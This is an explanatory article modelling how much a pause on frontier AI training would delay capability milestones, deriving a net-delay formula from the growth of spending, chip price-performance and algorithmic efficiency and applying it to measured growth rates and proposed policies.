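# How long a training pause delays AI capabilities: quantitative models

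## What a training pause delays and how the delay is measured

A training pause is a voluntary or legally binding halt to training AI models more capable than those that already exist. The most capable models at any time are known as frontier models, and most proposals for a pause concern only these. A one-year pause in frontier training may delay a given capability by less than a year, because chipmakers would keep improving chips, researchers would keep finding better training methods, and companies might keep buying hardware. Developers could use all of this in the first models they train after the pause. Quantitative models of a pause estimate how much this progress would shorten the delay.

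### Effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It depends on how much the developer spends on hardware and on price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that price-performance and algorithmic efficiency both rise over time, so a developer needs less and less hardware to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic gains take effect quickly because developers can use a better training method in their next training run.

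Effective compute combines spending, price-performance and better algorithms into one number. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write it as A × C, where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. Since C is spending times price-performance, the growth rates of the three factors multiply.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, supply a set of rates from the 2010s and early 2020s that will do as an illustration. Spending on the largest training runs grew 3.57-fold a year, price-performance 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold. Multiplied together:

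3.57 × 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 14

So effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which add instead of multiplying, that is 0.55 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 1.15 a year. If a developer's budget stays flat, its effective compute still grows 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9-fold a year, because it still gets better chips and better algorithms. Spending is then a frozen input, meaning one that has stopped growing. Much of the disagreement about pauses is about which inputs they freeze. Once the frozen inputs are specified, a short formula gives the delay if every input grows at a constant rate.

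### Net delay on a timeline

In a hypothetical example, a one-year pause begins in January 2027 and moves the arrival of a fixed level of capability, the milestone, from January 2030 to July 2030.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause length, δ | Calendar time for which training stops | 1 year |
| Remaining time, u | Time from the start of the pause to the date the milestone would have arrived without it | 3 years |
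| Net delay, D | How much later the milestone arrives because of the pause | 0.5 years |
| Recovered fraction, 1 − D/δ | Share of the pause that developers make up afterwards | 0.5 |

A recovered fraction of 1 means that the pause did not delay the milestone, and a fraction of 0 means that it delayed the milestone by its full length, δ. The fraction is negative if the delay is longer than δ, which can happen if the pause does lasting damage to the industry.

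Remaining time matters because it can set a minimum net delay. Suppose another milestone was due in April 2027, three months into the pause, and needs the kind of training run that the pause forbids. It cannot arrive before January 2028, however fast developers move afterwards, so its net delay is at least nine months. In general, when u is shorter than δ, D is at least δ − u. Only milestones due after the pause ends can avoid delay altogether.

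The delay from a pause can therefore be measured only against a specific milestone. Whitfill and colleagues illustrate this, though they model a lasting slowdown in compute growth rather than a pause. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. Under OpenAI's projection of its spending, they find that agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. The slowdown is the same in both cases, but the harder milestone is further off, so more of the progress toward it happens during the period of slow growth.

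Policy papers use much the same measure. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks how a regulator could limit catastrophic risk without delaying any capability milestone by more than a set number of months relative to full-speed development. This maximum delay represents the lead over a rival, and it applies to every milestone because a rival could overtake at any level of capability. Net delay therefore measures both the time a pause adds for safety work and how much of the lead it uses up.

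### The 2023 letter and the meanings of "pause"

The question became public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They added that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Later that year, a group of forecasters, activists and researchers worried about AI debated pausing online, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant, according to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten.

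They had some excuse. At least four different measures go by the name, and they freeze different inputs.

The letter asked developers to stop large training runs. Smaller runs, research into better algorithms and chip purchases could all continue. Developers lose the large runs and whatever they would have learned from them.

**Stopping capability research** goes further. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a stopgap rule that companies devote all their computing power to inference, meaning the running of existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training or experiments. The proposal concedes that human researchers would still find cheaper ways to run models, and that companies might generate training data early and store it for later. Labs would also keep adding chips. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months whether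 or not the lab is allowed to use it for research, so a lab that waits a year comes back with four times as much. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would also pause work on advanced AI systems, as ABC News reported in September in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

**Stopping chip purchases** is nearly the reverse, because developers may train whatever they like on the hardware they already have. Nobody prominent proposes exactly this, but a moratorium on data centers comes close. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes two efforts in the US Congress, one from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and one from the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Critics of data centers complain mostly about electricity bills, pollution and noise,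 but a moratorium would also slow AI progress by slowing the growth of hardware, while algorithms kept improving. Companies could still put newer chips into existing buildings, unless the law forbade that too.

**Capping run size** prohibits training runs above a fixed amount of compute and allows smaller ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. A fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time because rising algorithmic efficiency lets developers do more with the same compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. These estimates imply that a run at the cap gains a factor of ten in effective compute in about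 2.1 years at the slower rate and in under seven months at the faster one. Barnett concludes that governments would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research for the same reason.

In practice these measures overlap. When critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean, the institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that training compute is a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. A six-month pause defined that way is a temporary cap on training compute. The type of measure still affects how the delay is calculated. Chips accumulate without being used for training during a research halt, whereas training continues without the new chips during a data center moratorium, so an estimate of the delay from one cannot simply be applied to the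 other.

### The overhang argument

Alexander reports that the organizers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend the plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. One objection was that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause would fall between runs and not stop any of them.

The other objection, which has lasted longer, starts from the fact that AI improves through both better algorithms and better hardware. A pause slows algorithmic progress very slightly, since researchers have fewer large models on which to test their ideas, and it does not slow hardware progress at all. When the pause ends, every company rushes to train models that use six months of accumulated progress, and capabilities make in one jump the gains they would otherwise have made gradually. Gradual progress is safer because it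 gives people a chance to find and fix problems in relatively simple systems. The pause would therefore have made AI development more dangerous without delaying any capabilities due after it ended.

This argument, at least as Alexander summarizes it, counts hardware and algorithms but leaves out spending, the largest of the three factors in the multiplication above. At Gundlach and colleagues' rates, spending grows about 1.9-fold in six months. If budgets stayed flat during the pause, training runs afterward would be smaller by that factor than the old trend implied, however much chips had improved. Whether budgets would stay flat is disputed.

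The claim that a pause slows algorithms only "very slightly" also needs more support. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, agrees that algorithmic progress would continue during a pause and that governments would find it harder to restrict than compute. But he expects it to slow if a pause significantly reduced capabilities work and the computing power available for experiments. The letter's pause would have reduced neither by much, so the claim may hold for that pause but not for a halt on research.

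### Two limiting models

The word "overhang" has several meanings, and the most useful one for measuring delay comes from Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Impacts post *Cruxes for overhang*. The post defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly increase their systems' capabilities, especially by scaling up training compute, if they wanted to and were allowed to. Its size can be stated in orders of magnitude of training compute.

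Stein-Perlman describes two simplified models of what happens to the gap when the pause ends. In the first, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising while training is stopped, and developers return to it as soon as they are allowed to. Net delay is zero for any milestone due after the pause, and the recovered fraction is 1. In the example above, the milestone still arrives in January 2030. In the second model, progress resumes from where it stopped, at its old rate. Every later milestone slips by the length of the pause, so D = δ, the recovered fraction is 0, and the milestone arrives in January 2031. Stein-Perlman places the truth "somewhere in the middle, but I don't know where."

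The two models are crude, but they show that the two harms Alexander attributes to a six-month pause cannot both occur in full. The harms are a jump in capabilities at the end of the pause and the lead that a country or company loses to rivals who do not stop. If developers return at once to the underlying curve, there is a jump, but the country that paused also regains its lead. If progress merely resumes at the old rate, that country loses six months of its lead, but there is no jump. An opponent of pausing can still argue that each harm would occur in part.

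Answers to two of Stein-Perlman's questions would help decide between the models. He asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been had someone trained a model of that size in 2018, and whether a leading lab could carry out a run of 10^28 FLOP at short notice without wasting most of the computation. (The reference point when he wrote was GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP.) Developers should return quickly to the curve after a pause if capability depends almost entirely on size and labs can scale at will, but not if large runs depend on know-how that labs build up step by step.

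He gives two reasons for thinking that full catch-up is unrealistic. First, developers learn by doing. A run of 10^28 FLOP goes better for a lab that did one of 10^27 the year before, and a pause removes that intermediate step. Second, AI progress leads to more progress, because better models speed up research, earn revenue that pays for larger runs, attract investment and talent, and generate useful data. A pause interrupts these feedback loops, so the underlying curve would rise more slowly while training was stopped. By the same reasoning, the net delay could exceed the other limit, δ, if investors and researchers left the field during a long pause and progress then resumed more slowly than before.

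Jeffrey Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the feared sequence as a five-year ban followed by very rapid growth until capabilities are back on their previous trend, and its answer to the title question is "No". That counts against treating full catch-up as the default. But the historical evidence is limited, because a good test would need a technology with something like training compute that rose steadily until an outside force stopped it, and Stein-Perlman doubts that such a case exists.

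The delay also depends on how the pause ends. If a ceiling on training compute expires overnight, developers can immediately use all the compute available to them. If the ceiling rises gradually, it limits how fast they can scale up, and the net delay depends as much on the schedule for raising it as on the chips and algorithms accumulated during the pause.

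## Net delay when every input grows at a constant rate

Simple algebra gives the net delay if a ceiling on training ends all at once, developers immediately use everything that improved during the pause, and each input grows at a constant rate whenever it is unrestricted. For milestones far enough away, the delay depends only on the pause's length and the share of normal growth that stopped.

### Adding up growth rates

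The idea of effective compute goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which plotted the effective compute available to the largest experiments as a single curve.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes this as a product. With S for spending, P for price-performance and A for algorithmic efficiency, the effective compute in the largest training run is

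E = S × P × A

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log E = log S + log P + log A

If a quantity grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount each year. So the growth rates add too:

g = g_S + g_P + g_A

With base-ten logarithms, g is measured in orders of magnitude per year, so a forecast divides the number of orders of magnitude remaining by g. For example, Davidson's simplest estimate puts four orders of magnitude between AI that can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. At an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude per year, closing that gap takes eight years.

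### Deriving the delay

A pause interrupts the journey. The calculation below extends Davidson's product to a pause of length δ.

Let t be the number of years since the pause started, and let capability be the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute above the best model on that starting day. Without a pause, the best model at time t would have capability g × t, so a milestone due after u years requires capability g × u.

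Now split g into a part that the pause freezes, g_f, and a part that continues, g − g_f. For δ years nobody may train a stronger model, so the best model stays at zero. Meanwhile the model that developers could train, if the law let them, keeps improving at the rate g − g_f. On the day the pause ends it stands at

(g − g_f) × δ

and developers jump straight to it. From then on every input grows at its old rate, and the frozen ones start from the level at which they stopped. At any later time t, the best model stands at

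(g − g_f) × δ + g × (t − δ) = g × t − g_f × δ

This is the old path lowered by g_f × δ, which is the growth that the frozen inputs missed. The two paths run parallel, so developers never close the gap. The milestone arrives when the lower path reaches g × u:

g × t − g_f × δ = g × u

t = u + δ × g_f / g

Since the milestone was due at u, it is late by δ × g_f / g.

That result needs one correction. If the milestone is low enough to fall within the jump, the equation gives it an arrival date before the end of the pause. It has to wait until the pause ends, so it is δ − u late. The net delay is the larger of the two amounts:

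D = max(δ − u, δ × g_f / g)

For a distant milestone, D is δ × g_f / g, and developers recover a fraction 1 − g_f / g of the pause. This fraction is the share of growth that comes from the inputs that continue during the pause. If those inputs normally supply 60 percent of growth, developers make up 60 percent of the pause, whether it lasted six months or six years. A longer pause loses more progress, but developers also recover proportionally more afterward.

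For a near milestone, the net delay D is δ − u, so the recovered fraction is only u / δ. If a capability was due three months into a two-year pause, an eighth of the pause is recovered, even if nothing is frozen.

The boundary between near and distant milestones is u = δ × (1 − g_f / g), the time developers would normally have needed for the growth contained in the jump. It can come well before the pause ends. If 60 percent of growth continues through a two-year pause, milestones due after 1.2 years count as distant.

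*Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, bases much of its case for pausing on near milestones. It argues that a pause gains time if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended, and that someone who thinks this unlikely should expect less from pausing. The formula supports this, as well as the post's argument that a pause also delays distant milestones somewhat whenever an input stops growing.

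### A two-year pause in numbers

The rates in this example are invented round numbers: 0.40 orders of magnitude a year for spending, 0.15 for price-performance and 0.45 for algorithms. They add up to 1.00, so effective compute normally grows tenfold a year. The pause lasts two years.

| What stops growing | Frozen growth, g_f | Jump in effective compute at the end | Net delay, distant milestone | Net delay, milestone due after six months |
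|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (only training runs stop) | 0 | 100-fold | 0 years | 1.5 years |
| Spending | 0.40 | 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| Algorithms | 0.45 | 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Spending and algorithms | 0.85 | 2-fold | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Spending, algorithms and price-performance | 1.00 | None | 2 years | 2 years |

To check the spending row, suppose the milestone was due five years after the pause began. At the normal rate of 1.00 order of magnitude a year, it is 5.0 orders of magnitude away. During the two-year pause, price-performance and algorithms together add 0.60 a year, or 1.2 in all. The remaining 3.8 orders of magnitude take 3.8 years at the normal rate once training resumes. The milestone therefore arrives 5.8 years after the pause began, 0.8 years late.

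In the last column, the milestone is half an order of magnitude above the starting level. In the top three rows the jump is at least that large, so developers reach the milestone on the day the pause ends, whichever input was frozen. In the bottom two rows the jump is smaller, and developers need some more months of ordinary growth to reach it.

The top and bottom rows are the two simplified models from AI Impacts, in which developers either return to the underlying curve or resume from where they stopped. The formula also covers the cases between them. If only chips kept improving during the five-year ban in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, and they supplied 15 percent of growth as in this example, developers would recover only nine months, leaving capabilities more than four years behind the trend. To return fully to the trend, developers would also need the algorithms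 and budgets they would have had without the ban.

### The jump and the delay

Dividing the jump, in orders of magnitude, by g gives the number of years of ordinary progress that developers make in a day. For a distant milestone, those years and the net delay always add up to δ. In the spending row, the jump equals 1.2 years of progress and the net delay is 0.8 years. A critic who predicts a very large jump is therefore also predicting a small delay, and has to believe that nearly every input keeps growing.

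One commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* expects every input to keep growing during a pause. In the commenter's three-year scenario, three generations of chips each improve price-performance fourfold, for a factor of 64. Algorithms contribute at least another factor of 64, and budgets that double every year contribute a factor of eight. The product is about 32,000, or 4.5 orders of magnitude. Because no input stops growing, the formula gives no delay for a distant milestone. If budgets stayed flat, the total gain would be about 4,000-fold and the milestone would be delayed by about 0.6 years, because spending accounts for a fifth of the 4.5 orders of magnitude.

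The chip figure is very generous. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 1.4-fold a year, three years of better chips yield a factor of only 2.7. This makes the jump smaller but doesn't lengthen the delay, because slower chip growth would also have slowed progress without a pause. A pause delays a distant milestone only if it freezes growth in an input.

People who want a pause for the sake of preparation may care less about when a capability arrives than about the time between one capability and the next. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls the most useful period a critical window, when AI is close enough to a danger for researchers to study it but the danger has not yet arrived. Under constant growth, a pause that ends before such a window opens does not lengthen it, because both ends of the window move later by the same number of months. If the window lies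 inside the jump, developers skip it. In the spending row, every capability that would have appeared over the first 1.2 years arrives on the same day. The post concludes that a slowdown should last while AI passes through the window, which is hard to dispute on the arithmetic alone.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that one input stops while the others keep growing as before. *Against argument from overhang risk* objects that a pause would reduce demand for all the inputs to AI development, including chips, research into better chips, supporting infrastructure and new recruits to the field. The same commenter replies that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also sells to gamers, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising.

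The formula works with either view, because g_f is the total growth that the pause removes across all inputs, and it can include only part of an input's growth. If a two-year pause halved each of the three rates in the example, g_f would be 0.50 and distant milestones would arrive a year later. The formula does not determine how large g_f is.

Inputs also affect one another. Whitfill and colleagues make algorithmic progress depend on the compute available for experiments, so freezing compute would also stop part of that progress. Spending, however, could catch up after a pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that better chips and algorithms raise the expected return on a training run, which attracts more money once the pause is over. If budgets stood still for two years and then jumped back to their old trend, the delay in the spending row would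 fall from 0.8 years to zero.

Growth rates need not stay constant either, since chips improve in generations. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) also assume smooth growth in *The longest training run*, but they expect that modeling more realistic stepwise improvements would occasionally shift their results by a few months. A shift of that size hardly matters for a pause of several years, but a six-month pause could fall entirely between two generations, so that chips would not improve during it.

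The formula's error is larger when the overall growth rate changes lastingly. Davidson projects that, without counting AI that speeds up research, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run.

The effect of such a slowdown on the delay depends on its cause. Suppose total growth in the example would have halved on the day the pause ends, whatever developers had done in the meantime. The 0.8 orders of magnitude missing from the spending row would then take 1.6 years to make up at the slower rate. If everything had been frozen, the missing 2.0 orders of magnitude would take four years, twice the length of the pause.

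But some slowdowns depend on the scale developers have reached rather than on the date. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each further tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds a year to the wait for new capacity. A lab that held its spending flat for two years would face those longer waits later, so its delay would stay closer to 0.8 years. Accelerations can work the same way. Davidson's simulations suggest that AI's own contribution to research and the economy shortens the period he models by a factor of about 2.5, but a developer that comes out of a pause with weaker models also gets that help later.

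The jump cannot happen in a day, because training a large model takes months. In the simplest version of Sevilla and colleagues' model, the best length for a run is one divided by the growth rate of effective compute, measured in natural logarithms. A run longer than this would do worse than one that started later with better chips and algorithms. Tenfold growth a year is a rate of 2.3, so the best run lasts about five months.

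If developers have to start from scratch when the pause ends, the milestone due after six months slips by about 1.9 years instead of 1.5 in the top three rows. Milestones due shortly after the end of the pause would also slip a little, even with nothing frozen. Those due much later would not, since their training runs would have begun after the pause anyway. If developers needed longer than one run to catch up, the delay would reach later milestones too.

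The formula also makes capability depend only on effective compute. Davidson lists the factors this omits, notably data and simulated training environments. His framework also assumes that improving and scaling up the present approach to AI is enough, without the discovery of a new one. If a milestone required data that only a more advanced model could generate, that data would be a fourth input, and a training pause would freeze it. Multiplying the inputs together also implies that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. AI Impacts notes that some algorithmic improvements become possible, or worthwhile, only in larger training runs. Developers could not find those improvements while large runs were illegal, so a pause on training alone would still freeze some algorithmic progress.

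Finally, the first model after the pause gets the whole benefit of the accumulated algorithms. That is reasonable if developers train it from scratch. It is less reasonable if they continue training an old model because, as *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* argues, a better algorithm raises the value of future training but not of training already done.

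## What measured growth rates imply for the recovered fraction

For distant milestones, the recovered fraction equals the share of normal growth that continues during the pause, so estimating it requires measured growth rates. The newest headline figures for annual growth are about 2.5-fold for computing capacity and about sixfold for algorithmic efficiency. At these rates, developers would recover about 66 percent of a pause that froze only compute and about 34 percent of one that froze only algorithms.

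Neither rate is quite the right input for the formula. The first describes chip sales, not training runs. Researchers have to infer the second because they can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, and their published estimates differ widely.

### Computing capacity and spending

The 2.5-fold figure comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. It measures growth since 2024 in the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. In 2023, just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply increased demand for Nvidia's H100 chip, the rate was about sixfold. Epoch AI found some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

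Sales measure additions to the stock of computing capacity, but developers train on the whole stock they own. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock must eventually grow at the same rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year, which is already close to that rate.

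The compute in individual training runs has grown faster than that. The training compute of notable models doubles about every five months, or grows 5.3-fold a year, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as summarized in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). Training runs can outgrow the world's supply of chips for a while if leading developers buy a rising share of the chips, connect more of them at one site or train for longer. Developers are doing the first two. You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth in compute spending at threefold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

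Chip sales could also overstate the growth of training compute, because AI companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. If companies respond by using more of their chips to serve customers, they will have fewer for training.

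Even the compute reserved for research goes mostly to experiments. In one of their calculations, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of a developer's total compute. At that ratio, a lab could run about 11 percent fewer experiments and double its largest training run without buying more chips.

A count of arithmetic operations also leaves out some of what newer chips can do. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This matters for training too, because much of the work in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, is running the model.

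Two trends in leading AI supercomputers give a rough estimate of how fast price-performance improved. Epoch AI found that their performance doubled every nine months (2.5-fold a year) and their purchase cost every 13 months (1.9-fold a year). The ratio of these rates implies that a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before, close to the 1.4-fold rate in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. By this estimate, bigger budgets account for about 70 percent of the growth in hardware performance, measured in orders of magnitude.

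### Algorithmic efficiency

The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). They first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models were scored on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

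They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b covers everything else that makes a model better. To estimate k, they needed models that differ in compute but not in method, and they found them in three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

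e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is estimated from a dozen models. The first Llama generation implies fivefold progress a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. Other choices matter less. Tracking the models with the best methods (the highest b) instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to ninefold. Adding distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, lowers it to fivefold.

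Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress from the time horizons of AI agents. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they estimate that a 1 percent increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 percent. Dividing the growth rate of time horizons by 0.45 gives the growth rate of effective compute. They subtract the growth of training compute and attribute the remainder, about 3.5-fold a year, to algorithms. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. This method captures improvements made after a model's initial training, which matter a great deal for agents.

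The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher figure. It tracks how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. One commenter reads some of the results as a 16- to 26-fold drop per year and still considers the method biased upward, because later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training. The post measures how cheaply followers can reproduce existing capabilities. After a pause, developers would need new capabilities, and progress toward those could be slower.

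### The recovered fraction

Compute growth of 2.5-fold a year is 0.40 orders of magnitude, and sixfold algorithmic progress is 0.78, for a total of 1.18 a year. If a pause freezes compute but not algorithms, the recovered fraction is 0.78 / 1.18, or 66 percent. A two-year pause of this kind would delay a distant milestone by about eight months, and a two-year freeze on algorithms alone would delay it by about 16 months. With Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5-fold rate for compute, the delays are about 10 and 14 months.

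These combinations are flawed because both studies calculate algorithmic progress as the growth in capability left over after subtracting the contribution of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists credit to productivity because labor and capital do not account for it. The remainder should be combined with the same measure of compute growth that the researchers subtracted, and neither study subtracted chip sales.

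Their published figures give approximate values for the growth rates they did subtract. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods accounted for 0.297 of that, leaving about 0.25 for compute. At their value of k, that means training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues cite a seven-month doubling time for time horizons, which implies that effective compute grew nearly 14-fold a year. Dividing by 3.5 leaves about 3.9-fold for training compute.

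The table applies the frozen-share rule to several pairs of rates. All the percentages are calculations.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Recovered if the pause freezes only compute | Recovered if the pause freezes only algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (chip sales) | 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 66% | 34% |
| 2.5-fold (chip sales) | 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues) | 58% | 42% |
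| 4.5-fold (implied by Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 54% | 46% |
| 3.9-fold (implied by Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues) | 48% | 52% |
| 5.3-fold (Stanford's AI Index) | 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues) | 43% | 57% |

When each study's algorithmic estimate is paired with compute growth from the same study, the split between algorithms and compute is close to even, and a two-year freeze on either input alone delays capabilities by about a year. This near-even split is a better reading of the historical evidence than 66 and 34 percent. The chip-sales figure may describe the future better, once developers can no longer raise their share of the world's chips.

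A narrower pause, in which budgets stayed flat while chips and algorithms kept improving, would cause less delay. If spending would otherwise have grown 1.9-fold a year, and price-performance improved 1.3-fold and algorithms sixfold, the recovered fraction would be about 76 percent.

The statistical uncertainty is larger than any of these differences. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the recovered fraction for a compute freeze is between 0 and 81 percent using Ho and colleagues' full range for algorithmic progress, and between 42 and 80 percent using Whitfill and colleagues' interval.

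### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which discusses how developers might agree to limit the pace of progress. According to a Chinese news report on the article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities over the past few years. Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, a total that includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

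This is less compute than outsiders expected, and perhaps less than Anthropic expected. In 2025 the company said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a statement Willison reproduces on his blog.

A crude comparison illustrates what the disclosure could mean for a pause. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the best models of mid-2026 took 10^26, frontier training compute grew only fivefold in a little over three years, or about 1.6-fold a year. With algorithmic growth of sixfold a year, developers would then recover 78 percent of a compute freeze.

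But "most" allows exceptions, and the largest models are the most likely ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, considers a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. If that figure is right, compute grew about 2.3-fold a year and the recovered fraction falls to 68 percent. Both calculations compare one company's model with another's, so they are weak evidence compared with a proper series of training runs.

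The disclosure matters more for a cap on the size of training runs. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on its internal research. If he is right, a cap at that level would hold back very little progress. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A pause that took away this compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

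### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes the formula's assumption that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. It finds that two of the field's main advances yielded substantially larger gains at larger scales. One was the replacement of LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, by the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. Developers at the frontier gained a factor in the tens of thousands, while small developers saw algorithmic progress much closer to the pace of hardware. The measured rate therefore depends on the scale and the older algorithm that researchers choose for comparison.

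If this is right, some of the progress that the estimates attribute to algorithms came from running those algorithms on increasing amounts of compute, and a compute freeze would stop that progress too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the usual method attributes a threefold gain to compute and a 3.3-fold gain to algorithms.

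Now suppose the company had run its 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP, and that the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result. With compute held constant, switching to the new algorithms would have helped as much as using 2.5 times more compute with the old ones.

By Davidson's numbers, effective compute normally grows tenfold in a year. If compute is frozen for that year, the usual method gives 3.3-fold growth, or 52 percent of the normal progress in orders of magnitude. The corrected figure is 40 percent. If algorithms are frozen instead, effective compute grows threefold, or 48 percent of normal progress. With the corrected figure, the two fractions add up to 88 percent, because about 12 percent of the progress requires both new algorithms and more compute, and either freeze prevents it.

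Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve its own software on fixed hardware, but the same problem arises in a compute freeze. He thinks the bias is probably small in companies' internal estimates, because he guesses that they compare new models with recent ones, which leaves little time for compute to grow in between. That reasoning doesn't apply to estimates that span many years and a large increase in compute.

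The evidence for scale dependence is mixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Anson Ho, tested whether better algorithms had changed how quickly performance improves with scale, and found the effect negligible in its data. The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues assumes that progress does not depend on scale, but only because they had too little data to test this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes the newer evidence as conclusive and rejects the simple multiplier.

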